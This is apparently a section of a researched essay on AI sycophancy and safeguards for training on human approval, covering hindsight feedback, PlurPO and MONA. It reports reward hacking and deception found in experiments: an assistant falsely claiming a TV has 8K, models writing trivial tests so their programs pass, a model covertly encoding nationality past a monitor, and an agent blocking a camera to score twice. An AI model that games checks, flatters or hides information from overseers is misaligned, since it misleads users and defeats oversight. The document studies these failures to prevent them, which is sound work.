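The simple view needs no judge of truth or merit, but pleasure in the moment is only a small part of what a hedonist wants to maximise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism* defines prudential hedonism as the view that the best life is the one with the most pleasure after subtracting pain, and it doesn't matter when the pleasure comes. In the example, praise gives the founder 0.8 more pleasure than criticism on the night. If fixing the plan brings more than 0.8 of extra pleasure over the following years, the criticism gives the founder a better life by the hedonist's standard.

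A signal also differs from the pleasure it stands for. Gabriel and colleagues point out that there is no tool for measuring pleasure, so researchers use proxies such as asking people how they feel. Proxies that are easy to collect are often only weakly connected to well-being. Health, for example, may be a worse proxy towards the end of life than one would expect. Gabriel and colleagues cite a study in which current illness explained only 20% of the variation in people's reported well-being. People from different cultures may also use the same rating scale differently, so people who give the same score may feel different amounts of pleasure.

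People also adapt to the systems they use, so a measure of their success can miss a system's faults. In another study Gabriel and colleagues cite, people using deliberately degraded versions of a search engine succeeded as often as people using the original, because they had learned to work around the faults. Someone who had adapted to a poor assistant might likewise report being as satisfied as ever.

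A hedonist could instead aim to reduce suffering. Gabriel and colleagues describe the U-index, which measures how much time people spend in an unpleasant state. It avoids comparing degrees of happiness, but it doesn't measure how good the remaining time is. An assistant rewarded for lowering it might talk the founder out of starting any business, since even a successful one involves many unpleasant hours.

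### If pleasure could be measured perfectly

Suppose a device recorded exactly how much pleasure and pain everyone felt at every moment, and no system could tamper with it. Developers could then use total pleasure minus pain, over everyone's lives, as an AI's reward. For a hedonist who holds the simple view, raising this reward would be the same as making lives better, so the AI would have no gap between proxy and target to exploit.

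On this view, a system that altered the founder's brain to produce lasting delight would have done the founder good, provided nobody else lost more than the founder gained. This hedonist could treat the ban on altering or deceiving people as a precaution against bad measurement, and drop it once the measurement was perfect.

Everyone else would have more reason to object, because the dispute would no longer be about measurement errors. A system that maximised perfectly measured pleasure might well build something like Nozick's experience machine. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) presents that thought experiment as an argument for theories on which well-being consists in getting what one wants or having certain objectively good things. The measuring device wouldn't help a truth-adjusted hedonist much either. It would correctly record the mistaken founder's delight, but someone would still have to find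 out that the founder's plan was flawed.

Even the hedonist would have practical worries. The device measures pleasure as it happens, but an assistant has to act on predictions about years to come, and optimisation can exploit errors in those predictions just as it can exploit errors in a signal. The developer might also be wrong about hedonism. If they think it 80% likely to be true and irreversibly turn people's lives into pleasant illusions, they accept a 20% chance of having made a terrible mistake.

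### The paradox of hedonism

Philosophers have long suspected that people who aim at pleasure get less of it. Henry Sidgwick named this the paradox of hedonism. After a mental crisis in his early twenties, Mill concluded that people are happy only when their minds are on something other than their own happiness. If machines that aim at our pleasure also produced less of it, that would count against rewarding them for it. Whether they would depends on what causes the paradox. *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism* (Dietz, 2018) compares three explanations.

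One explanation is that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy. They typically expect an event to affect their mood for much longer than it does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most plausible explanation. Such mistakes would matter less for an AI system that could learn from millions of people how long these feelings last.

Another is that the greatest pleasures come from goods like love and friendship, which someone who does everything for their own pleasure can't have. This doesn't obviously apply to the assistant, which would be seeking the founder's pleasure, not its own. The founder could still care about friends for their own sake.

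Dietz develops the third explanation from the eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler. It starts from the claim that people are pleased only if there is something they want for its own sake and believe to be the case. Someone who wants only pleasure can therefore be pleased only by believing that they have pleasure, or will have it. That belief might make itself true once formed, but they have no evidence for it beforehand, and on a leading view of rationality, people should believe only what they have evidence for. On that view, a rational person with no other desires cannot form the belief, and so cannot be pleased. Someone who also wants to write a novel can be pleased, because the pages they write are evidence that they are getting what they want.

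According to Dietz, this version of the paradox would affect even ideal agents and people who want only others' pleasure. But it is not much of an obstacle for an assistant whose user wants things other than pleasure. The founder wants a working business and can be pleased by evidence of having one. The problem would arise if the assistant made the founder easier to please by removing every desire except the one for pleasure. Someone who thinks pleasure is a feeling can reject the argument altogether, since morphine seems to produce comfort without any belief about getting what one wants.

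The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no version of the paradox of hedonism is a convincing objection to prudential hedonism, and that the paradox is better understood as advice not to think about pleasure too much. But Dietz's *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism* argues that the paradox supports a more defensible objection than philosophers have commonly recognised, and that the same challenge applies to theories based on satisfying desires and to hybrid theories.

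Mill's own response is more useful for designing rewards. He never doubted that happiness was the test of all rules of conduct, but he thought people should aim at something else. A hedonist developer could likewise reward accurate advice and occasionally check whether users' lives were going better. If Mill was right that "Ask yourself whether you are happy and you cease to be so," requesting a mood rating after every reply could lower the mood being measured.

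### Rewarding growth in a simulated world

Lehman's *Machine Love* tries to reward flourishing itself. Lehman defines love as the skill of supporting someone's growth on their own terms, which doesn't require feeling or imitating affection. The paper tests the idea on a simulated person who moves around a grid of 64 squares. The person has five needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: bodily needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation. Some squares satisfy a need, and the person attends to the lowest unmet need.

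Each square has a salience, which is how attractive it is, and a replenishment rate $\rho$, which is how well it meets the need. Needs run from 0 to 100 and fall by 1 at every step, while the right square adds $7\rho$. Filling an empty need therefore takes

$$\frac{100}{7\rho - 1}$$

steps. An ordinary square, with a rate of 1, takes about 17. An attractive but unsatisfying square with a rate of 0.25 takes about 133, and by then even a full bodily need would have run out. The person has to leave to eat before belonging is satisfied, then goes back to the same square, and rarely gets as far as esteem or self-actualisation. Lehman uses such squares to represent things like compulsive scrolling.

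When an algorithm redesigned the grid to maximise engagement, engagement and flourishing (the average number of needs met) both rose at first. Flourishing then fell as the algorithm filled the grid with attractive but unsatisfying squares.

Nobody can directly observe a real person's needs, so Lehman next replaced the true measure with a language model's judgement. The model, an OpenAI system from before ChatGPT's release, read a log of the person's activities, such as "browsed social media for 280 minutes", and judged whether the person was growing. Optimising for its answer produced an average flourishing of 3.60, compared with 2.38 when optimising for engagement.

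Lehman also reports 3.40 for optimising flourishing directly, which would mean that the judge did better than the true measure. This is hard to reconcile with the same appendix, which says that the judge's confidence soon passed 99.9% and kept the search from reaching the levels of direct optimisation. The paper elsewhere compares the judge's result with two unoptimised grids, so the 3.40 may belong to one of those. Either way, a judge that is almost certain about every good grid can't guide a search towards better ones.

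The judge also treated hours spent on social media as a sign that someone was doing badly, even for simulated people who had found a supportive creative community there. Letting the system ask people about their experience corrected this mistake. But it also makes the reward depend on self-reports, and a founder who has been flattered for months might sincerely but wrongly report that they are growing.

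These experiments show that engagement and flourishing can diverge, but they don't measure how often this happens. Lehman decided what the simulated people needed, language models generated their side of the conversations, and no humans took part. He says that tests with people are an important next step and that Maslow's hierarchy needn't be literally true.

He also accepts that optimising any fixed measure of flourishing could go wrong, for instance by making a system paternalistic. He suggests, among other things, letting users opt out and using several conceptions of love at once. The system would act where the conceptions agree and avoid anything that is deeply harmful under any of them. The accounts of pleasure in the table above differ on the three replies, so a system that applied this rule to them would often have little agreement to act on.

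### Making well-being the target

*Positive Alignment* (2026) also does not choose between theories of well-being. It argues that their elements support one another. Developing virtues helps people achieve meaningful goals, and this satisfies their desires and makes them happy.

That may be true over a lifetime, but a reward has to rank replies when the elements conflict. The reward in the worked example was already a mixture, with a weight of 0.6 on quality and 0.4 on what now stands for pleasure, and lavish praise narrowly won. With a weight of $w$ on quality, criticism beats praise only if

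$$0.9w + 0.2(1-w) > 0.4w + 1.0(1-w)$$

which requires $w$ to be above about 0.62. A developer who wants to include every theory still has to choose the weights, and a small change can reverse the result.

More practically, Anderson and colleagues propose that providers offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Ordinary preference training would remain the default for tasks like coding and summarising. They cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off.

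Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply once. Repeated for weeks, it can help the user put off an honest look at the situation, and rating each reply separately would not penalise this. Anderson and colleagues would therefore ask willing users days or weeks later about outcomes such as regret and progress towards their goals. Researchers could also use established questionnaires, such as the PERMA Profiler, which covers several aspects of flourishing.

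Such outcomes arrive too late and too rarely to train on easily. One remedy is a second model that predicts from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out. If $\Phi(s_t)$ is its prediction after turn $t$, the developer can add the change in the prediction to the reward at each turn. Over a conversation of $T$ turns, these additions come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

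If the developer sets $\Phi$ to zero at the end, the total is the same whatever the assistant does. During training, the predictions help identify which turns mattered, without changing which policy is best. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions can't determine what a good outcome is.

Critics could say that delayed measurement is too noisy and intrusive to use. Anderson and colleagues reply that the current alternative is to optimise proxies like engagement, which nobody audits and which also shape people's lives. This is a fair criticism of engagement, but it doesn't show that follow-up surveys are good enough to train on, and the paper reports no experiment that trains on them.

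Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer people's choices. Others might prefer to leave training alone and add these options to the product. Anderson and colleagues think a model trained for short-term approval would keep working against the options. That is plausible, though telling current models to put accuracy first has already reduced sycophancy considerably in tests.

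Regret is also an ambiguous measure. The founder who hears the criticism and abandons the plan may spend years wondering what would have happened. The founder who is praised may lose their savings and regret it, or may by then depend on the assistant's encouragement and report no regret.

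## Which safeguards make optimising approval safer?

Developers will probably keep training on approval in some form, because it is easier to collect than regret that surfaces years later. They can still limit how strongly training optimises for it, change who approves and what those people know, choose when approval counts, and reward other things alongside it.

### Limiting the pressure

The simplest safeguard is to train less. Developers can raise the KL penalty, which keeps a policy near its starting point, or stop training early, while the reward is still rising. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), gives two objections to this. Distance from the starting policy is not directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. It is also difficult to decide how much to limit training when nobody can detect that a policy is exploiting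 its reward.

The worked example with three replies to the founder's plan helps to locate the second problem. Suppose experts could score the true quality of any reply. For a gap $d$ between two average qualities to be about twice its standard error, the experts would have to score roughly

$$n \approx \frac{4(v_1+v_2)}{d^2}$$

replies at each setting, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of quality. Quality fell by about 0.07 between $\beta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.01$, and some 50 replies per setting would reveal that. Moving from 0.05 to the best setting, 0.035, gains only about 0.005, and detecting this would take nearly 5,000. A developer who can't find the exact peak therefore loses little, because the curve is flat there.

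Finding the experts is the hard part. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted more wrong answers after the model's training than before, so ratings from people like them could keep rising after true quality had started to fall. The OpenAI experiments on overoptimisation used a "gold" reward model in place of the expert, but developers have no such model for real conversations.

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits optimisation pressure by picking at random from the top fraction $q$ of what a trusted starting policy would do, rather than choosing the highest-scoring option. No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under that policy. In the worked example, picking from the top half of replies by reward gives criticism 96% of the time and an average quality of 0.88, slightly better than the best KL penalty. Picking from the top tenth gives lavish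 praise 20% of the time and an average quality of 0.80, and picking from the top fiftieth gives only praise. Farquhar and colleagues object that developers have no good way to choose the fraction or the starting distribution.

Developers can also restrict what a system may do, for instance by preventing an agent that operates a computer from permanently deleting files. This is sensible, but there are usually many ways to get the same result, and it is hard to block all the dangerous ones. Such restrictions also don't prevent flattery, because the harmful action is an ordinary reply.

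### Approvers with more time and help

In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. Giving evaluators more time, or a second model that points out errors, should make it harder for a bad answer to win their approval. Researchers call these methods scalable oversight. Farquhar and colleagues consider them useful but say that every method proposed so far works only up to a point.

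A developer can pay people to deliberate at length on a sample of replies outside live conversations, or even commission a research team to judge them, and then fit the reward model to the verdicts. Because careful judgement is slow, the sample will be smaller, so the reward model will be trained on fewer kinds of reply.

The extra information also has to be about the specific case. General warnings that a chatbot may flatter people barely changed its influence on them. The founder needs to know whether this plan has a flaw, and sometimes the only way to find out is to see how the plan turns out.

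### Approval in hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that much of the trouble with ordinary feedback comes from relying on raters' predictions. Someone who rates advice straight after getting it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice influences that guess. They propose simulating the consequences and showing them to the rater before asking for a rating.

Let $z$ be a customer's state of mind after talking to a shopping assistant, $s$ the facts about the products, and $U$ how well things turn out for the customer. Immediate and hindsight ratings then stand for two different averages:

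$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

In the first case, $b$ is what the customer now believes about the products. In the second, $P$ is what a simulator predicts without access to the conversation. The assistant can change $z$ by talking. This affects what the customer buys in both cases, but it affects what they think they have bought only in the first.

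Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none in the shop has it. Liang and colleagues score buying nothing as 0, buying a product that fails the requirement as −1, and buying a suitable one as the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the assistant falsely says that a set has 8K, the customer buys it and immediately rates the assistant highly. If the customer instead gives the rating after seeing the resolution, the rating is low and the assistant is penalised for the lie.

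Liang and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters this way, using a larger language model as both the customers and the simulator. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the true score fell below zero, whereas training on hindsight ratings raised both. They then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained assistants. Each person rated the assistant, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, and rated it again.

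| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that people liked the two assistants about equally before they learned the outcome. A comparison based on immediate ratings, like OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o, would therefore not have revealed which assistant was worse.

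Shopping suits this method unusually well because participants had an assigned requirement and a yes-or-no answer arrived within minutes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect, and the founder's business involves such a chain. Training on hindsight also reduced sycophancy only slightly on a general benchmark, where lower scores are better: the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight 0.667.

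Feedback given in hindsight can miss the harm of things that didn't happen. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing further, so they would have had no reason to blame an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase. The booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to do something similar.

Liang and colleagues argue that a flawed simulator is tolerable because its errors don't depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant has no reason to try to influence them. This rules out misleading the simulator, but an assistant could still exploit the errors already there. If the simulator overrates one brand, training will favour advice that leads people to buy it. And if years of advice have changed what someone wants, their approval in hindsight reflects those changed wants, a flaw Hibbard admitted in his own plan.

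### Approval from the other people involved

Hindsight helps little with a quarrel between friends, because no later fact settles who was right. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (October 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues still use immediate judgements, but from more judges. They suggest that models flatter partly because training focuses on the user and leaves out the other people the advice affects.

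The PlurPO method needs no human raters. A frozen copy of the model reads a user's problem and lists the people with a stake in it. For a researcher who is too busy to write conference reviews and wants an AI to write them, it listed the papers' authors, the area chair handling the papers and the researcher's partner. The model being trained writes ten replies, some from those people's points of view. The frozen copy labels each reply as endorsing the user's action or pushing back, then simulates whether each person, including the user, would accept or veto that stance. Training favours replies that everyone accepts over those that anyone vetoes.

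Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PlurPO on the kinds of message used in the *Science* study of sycophancy. When users stated an intention to do harm, the model's endorsement rate fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. When forum readers had judged the user to be at fault, the rate at which the model wrongly took the user's side fell from 75.0% to 34.1%. When given each party's account of the same conflict in turn, the model cleared both parties 62.9% of the time before training and 26.6% after. On general requests for advice, the gap between the model's endorsement rate and that of human advisers shrank from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points, averaged over four models.

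The first figure, an endorsement rate, again leaves out replies that take no side, so it can exaggerate the fall in endorsements. One of the four models, Qwen3-8B, took a side in 15.7% of its replies to harmful statements before training and 85.5% afterwards. If the reported rates roughly hold for that model, its explicit endorsements fell only from about 5% of all replies to 3%, while its explicit criticism rose from about 10% to 83%, so the training mostly taught it to object.

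Objecting was probably the right thing for the model to learn in that case. The researchers also trained a comparison model to stay neutral, and when a user admitted to cheating on his girlfriend, its reply called his feelings valid and didn't mention the cheating. But PlurPO also made the model more likely to blame users whom forum readers had cleared. Some of the trained models also answered as if they had been wronged and described their own hurt feelings, until an extra round of training corrected this.

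The simulated judges may also rely on stereotypes about how a mother or a manager would react. No people took part, so nobody knows whether using such a model would lead people to reconcile with others. The method protects users least when their choices affect nobody else. The founder's family might veto praise for a plan that risks the household's income, but nobody would object on the founder's behalf if they lived alone on savings.

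### Approving actions before their results are known

Simulated judges and hindsight ratings change what approval is based on, while a 2014 proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, changes how an agent uses it. His approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In chess, for example, it would pick the move its overseer would think best on reflection, whereas an ordinary goal-directed agent would pick the move most likely to win.

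Such an agent can do only what looks good to both itself and the overseer, so it misses good moves that the overseer wouldn't recognise as good. But it also doesn't plan ways to raise its later ratings. Christiano also expects its failures to be milder. If a bored overseer rates carelessly, the agent will be careless, whereas a badly specified goal can produce an agent that works against its users and hides it from them.

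How the overseer rates actions still matters. Suppose an agent must choose between a bridge and a detour. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the other, the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the agent drives onto the bridge. If the overseer instead rates how good the results would be, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for the detour, the agent takes the detour, because the bridge's expected rating is only 0.99.

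A stronger objection is that an agent that searches enough possible actions may find one whose description alone misleads the overseer. Christiano proposes keeping the overseer somewhat more capable than the agent, starting with a human overseeing a weak system and improving both together. This assumes the agent can't hide what it knows, and preventing that is an unsolved problem.

### MONA

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, turns a similar idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step $i$ with its own reward and everything that follows. MONA credits it only with an immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will prove:

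$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when the agent chooses an action, it has no incentive to influence rewards at later steps. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

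In one experiment, for example, a language model had to solve small programming problems in two steps. First it wrote ten tests, and another model scored them for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Then it wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. The test reward had a tenth of the weight of the program reward.

One of the actual problems is to decide whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. The model could write varied tests, or it could write ten tests whose answer is always yes, then a program that always answers yes. Suppose the model's genuine attempt at a solution would pass 70% of the varied tests.

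| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| All with the same answer | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Ordinary training credits the model's choice of tests with the total reward for the task, so it teaches the model to write easy tests. MONA credits that choice only with its immediate reward, which is the same whether or not the tests are easy. In the experiment, both methods used the same scoring. Ordinary training earned more measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

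The experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model that already programmed well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They warn that this instruction affected its learning in subtle ways. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that looks up the expected answer to each test.

For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix sycophancy in single replies. Lavish praise for the founder's plan earns approval immediately. MONA is more useful if the assistant keeps the company's accounts for a year. Ordinary training on the founder's eventual satisfaction would reward a false entry made today if it left the founder happier next year. With MONA, the reward for that entry depends only on the overseer's judgement of it today, although an overseer who can't tell that it is false may still approve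 it.

### Why later outcomes have to stay out

MONA's protection depends on keeping actual results out of the approval, so it conflicts with hindsight feedback. Farquhar and colleagues show why with simulated loan applications, which they built so that nationality always predicted the right answer. A model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite, making the same thin margin between income and spending sound fine for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one. This didn't happen with MONA.

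The researchers then replaced the overseer's opinion with a test run. A frozen copy of the model made the decision, and its success served as the approval for the rewriting. The smuggling came back because the new model had learned to influence the frozen copy.

A cleverer overseer may fail in a similar way. It could use a prediction market to estimate how well each rewritten application will do. Traders who spotted the hidden nationality would bid up the price without mentioning it, so the overseer would reward the trick without knowing about it.

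Hindsight helps when an assistant gives advice once and plays no further part, and the result is easy to see. Foresight is safer for an agent that acts over many steps and could arrange what its raters later see. Farquhar and colleagues recommend foresight for very capable future systems, with other methods to handle single-step problems such as flattery.

Relying on an overseer's foresight reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval at each step exactly matches how well that expert would do from there, but real approval is less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought closer monitoring was enough.

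### What happens when approval is learned

Their third experiment is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the original project's published results to confirm the contrast between the methods, then replaced the exact approval with a learned approximation, as any real developer would have to.

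| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Learned approval seems to have preserved safety but lowered performance by 88 percentage points. However, the best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the table can't separate the effects of learned approval and brief training. Most settings also had only one run. An agent that rarely manages to push a box anywhere has little opportunity to cheat, and Heath himself asks whether the approval restrained the agent or just taught it too little.

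Heath's approval signal also depended on labelled examples of cheating. It was the difference between a prediction of intended behaviour and a prediction of cheating, and the predictors were trained on labelled examples of both. MONA's main attraction is that it should work when the overseer can't recognise the cheating. A fair test would leave out those labels and train for as long as the original.

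Imperfect approval can still work. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the exact approval in the same grid, they could still get good behaviour without cheating if they let the agent look a few steps ahead, but looking too far ahead brought the cheating back. Random noise is also less harmful than the errors of an overseer who likes flattery.

### Adding other rewards

Developers rarely train on approval alone. They can add automatic checks, such as whether a program runs, and judgements by an AI model that applies written principles. Wang and colleagues argue that each source of reward has its own weakness. Human raters reward an authoritative tone and neat formatting. AI judges pass their blind spots on to the model being trained. Automatic checks cover only the final answer, so a model can earn the reward by guessing the answer and inventing the reasoning.

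Combining safeguards helps to the extent that their gaps don't overlap. Suppose a false but flattering reply gets past a human rater 30% of the time, an AI judge 20% and a fact-check 10%. If these failures are independent, it gets past all three 0.6% of the time. If the same confident manner causes every failure, the figure could be as high as 10%, and training will reinforce that manner.

Safety also depends on how developers combine the signals for approval and accuracy. In a weighted sum, a false reply can still earn a high reward if it pleases the user enough. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a penalty that reduces the reward for endorsing a false belief. A stricter rule gives no reward to a reply that fails the fact-check. Like the truth-adjusted reward, though, this rule gives the assistant no reason to point out the flaw, so the developer would have to reward that as well.

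Written principles work only if someone applies them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its flattering update in April 2025. The choice of principles also matters, since some that Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave to AI judges, such as social harmony, favoured flattery.

### Tests that can stop a release

A test kept out of training is useful because the policy hasn't learned to pass it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the bad behaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect. Their loan experiment isn't good evidence for this comparison. The model that covertly passed on nationality almost never triggered the monitor, but in one run they reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so that the model was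 rewarded for mentioning nationality, and it still hid it.

After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI announced changes mainly to how it decides on releases.

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its release process, and improve its other automated tests and its A/B tests.
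- It would give more weight to experts who try a model by hand.
- In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model before release and comment on it.

These changes address the mistake OpenAI had admitted, but none of them commits the company to dropping thumbs-up ratings from the reward. OpenAI announced them days after the withdrawal, so the announcement contains plans but no results. The closest later evidence is the 2026 comparison of eight models, in which GPT-6 Astra was among the less sycophantic. Better screening could explain this, but so could changes in training, and nobody ran the same test on OpenAI's models from before the new process.

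A blocking test also gets weaker each time a developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose a sycophantic model has a 10% chance of passing. If a company tries ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Fresh test questions and testers who look for problems the questions don't cover both help. Volunteers may help less with flattery, since participants in the *Science* experiments seldom seemed to notice it.
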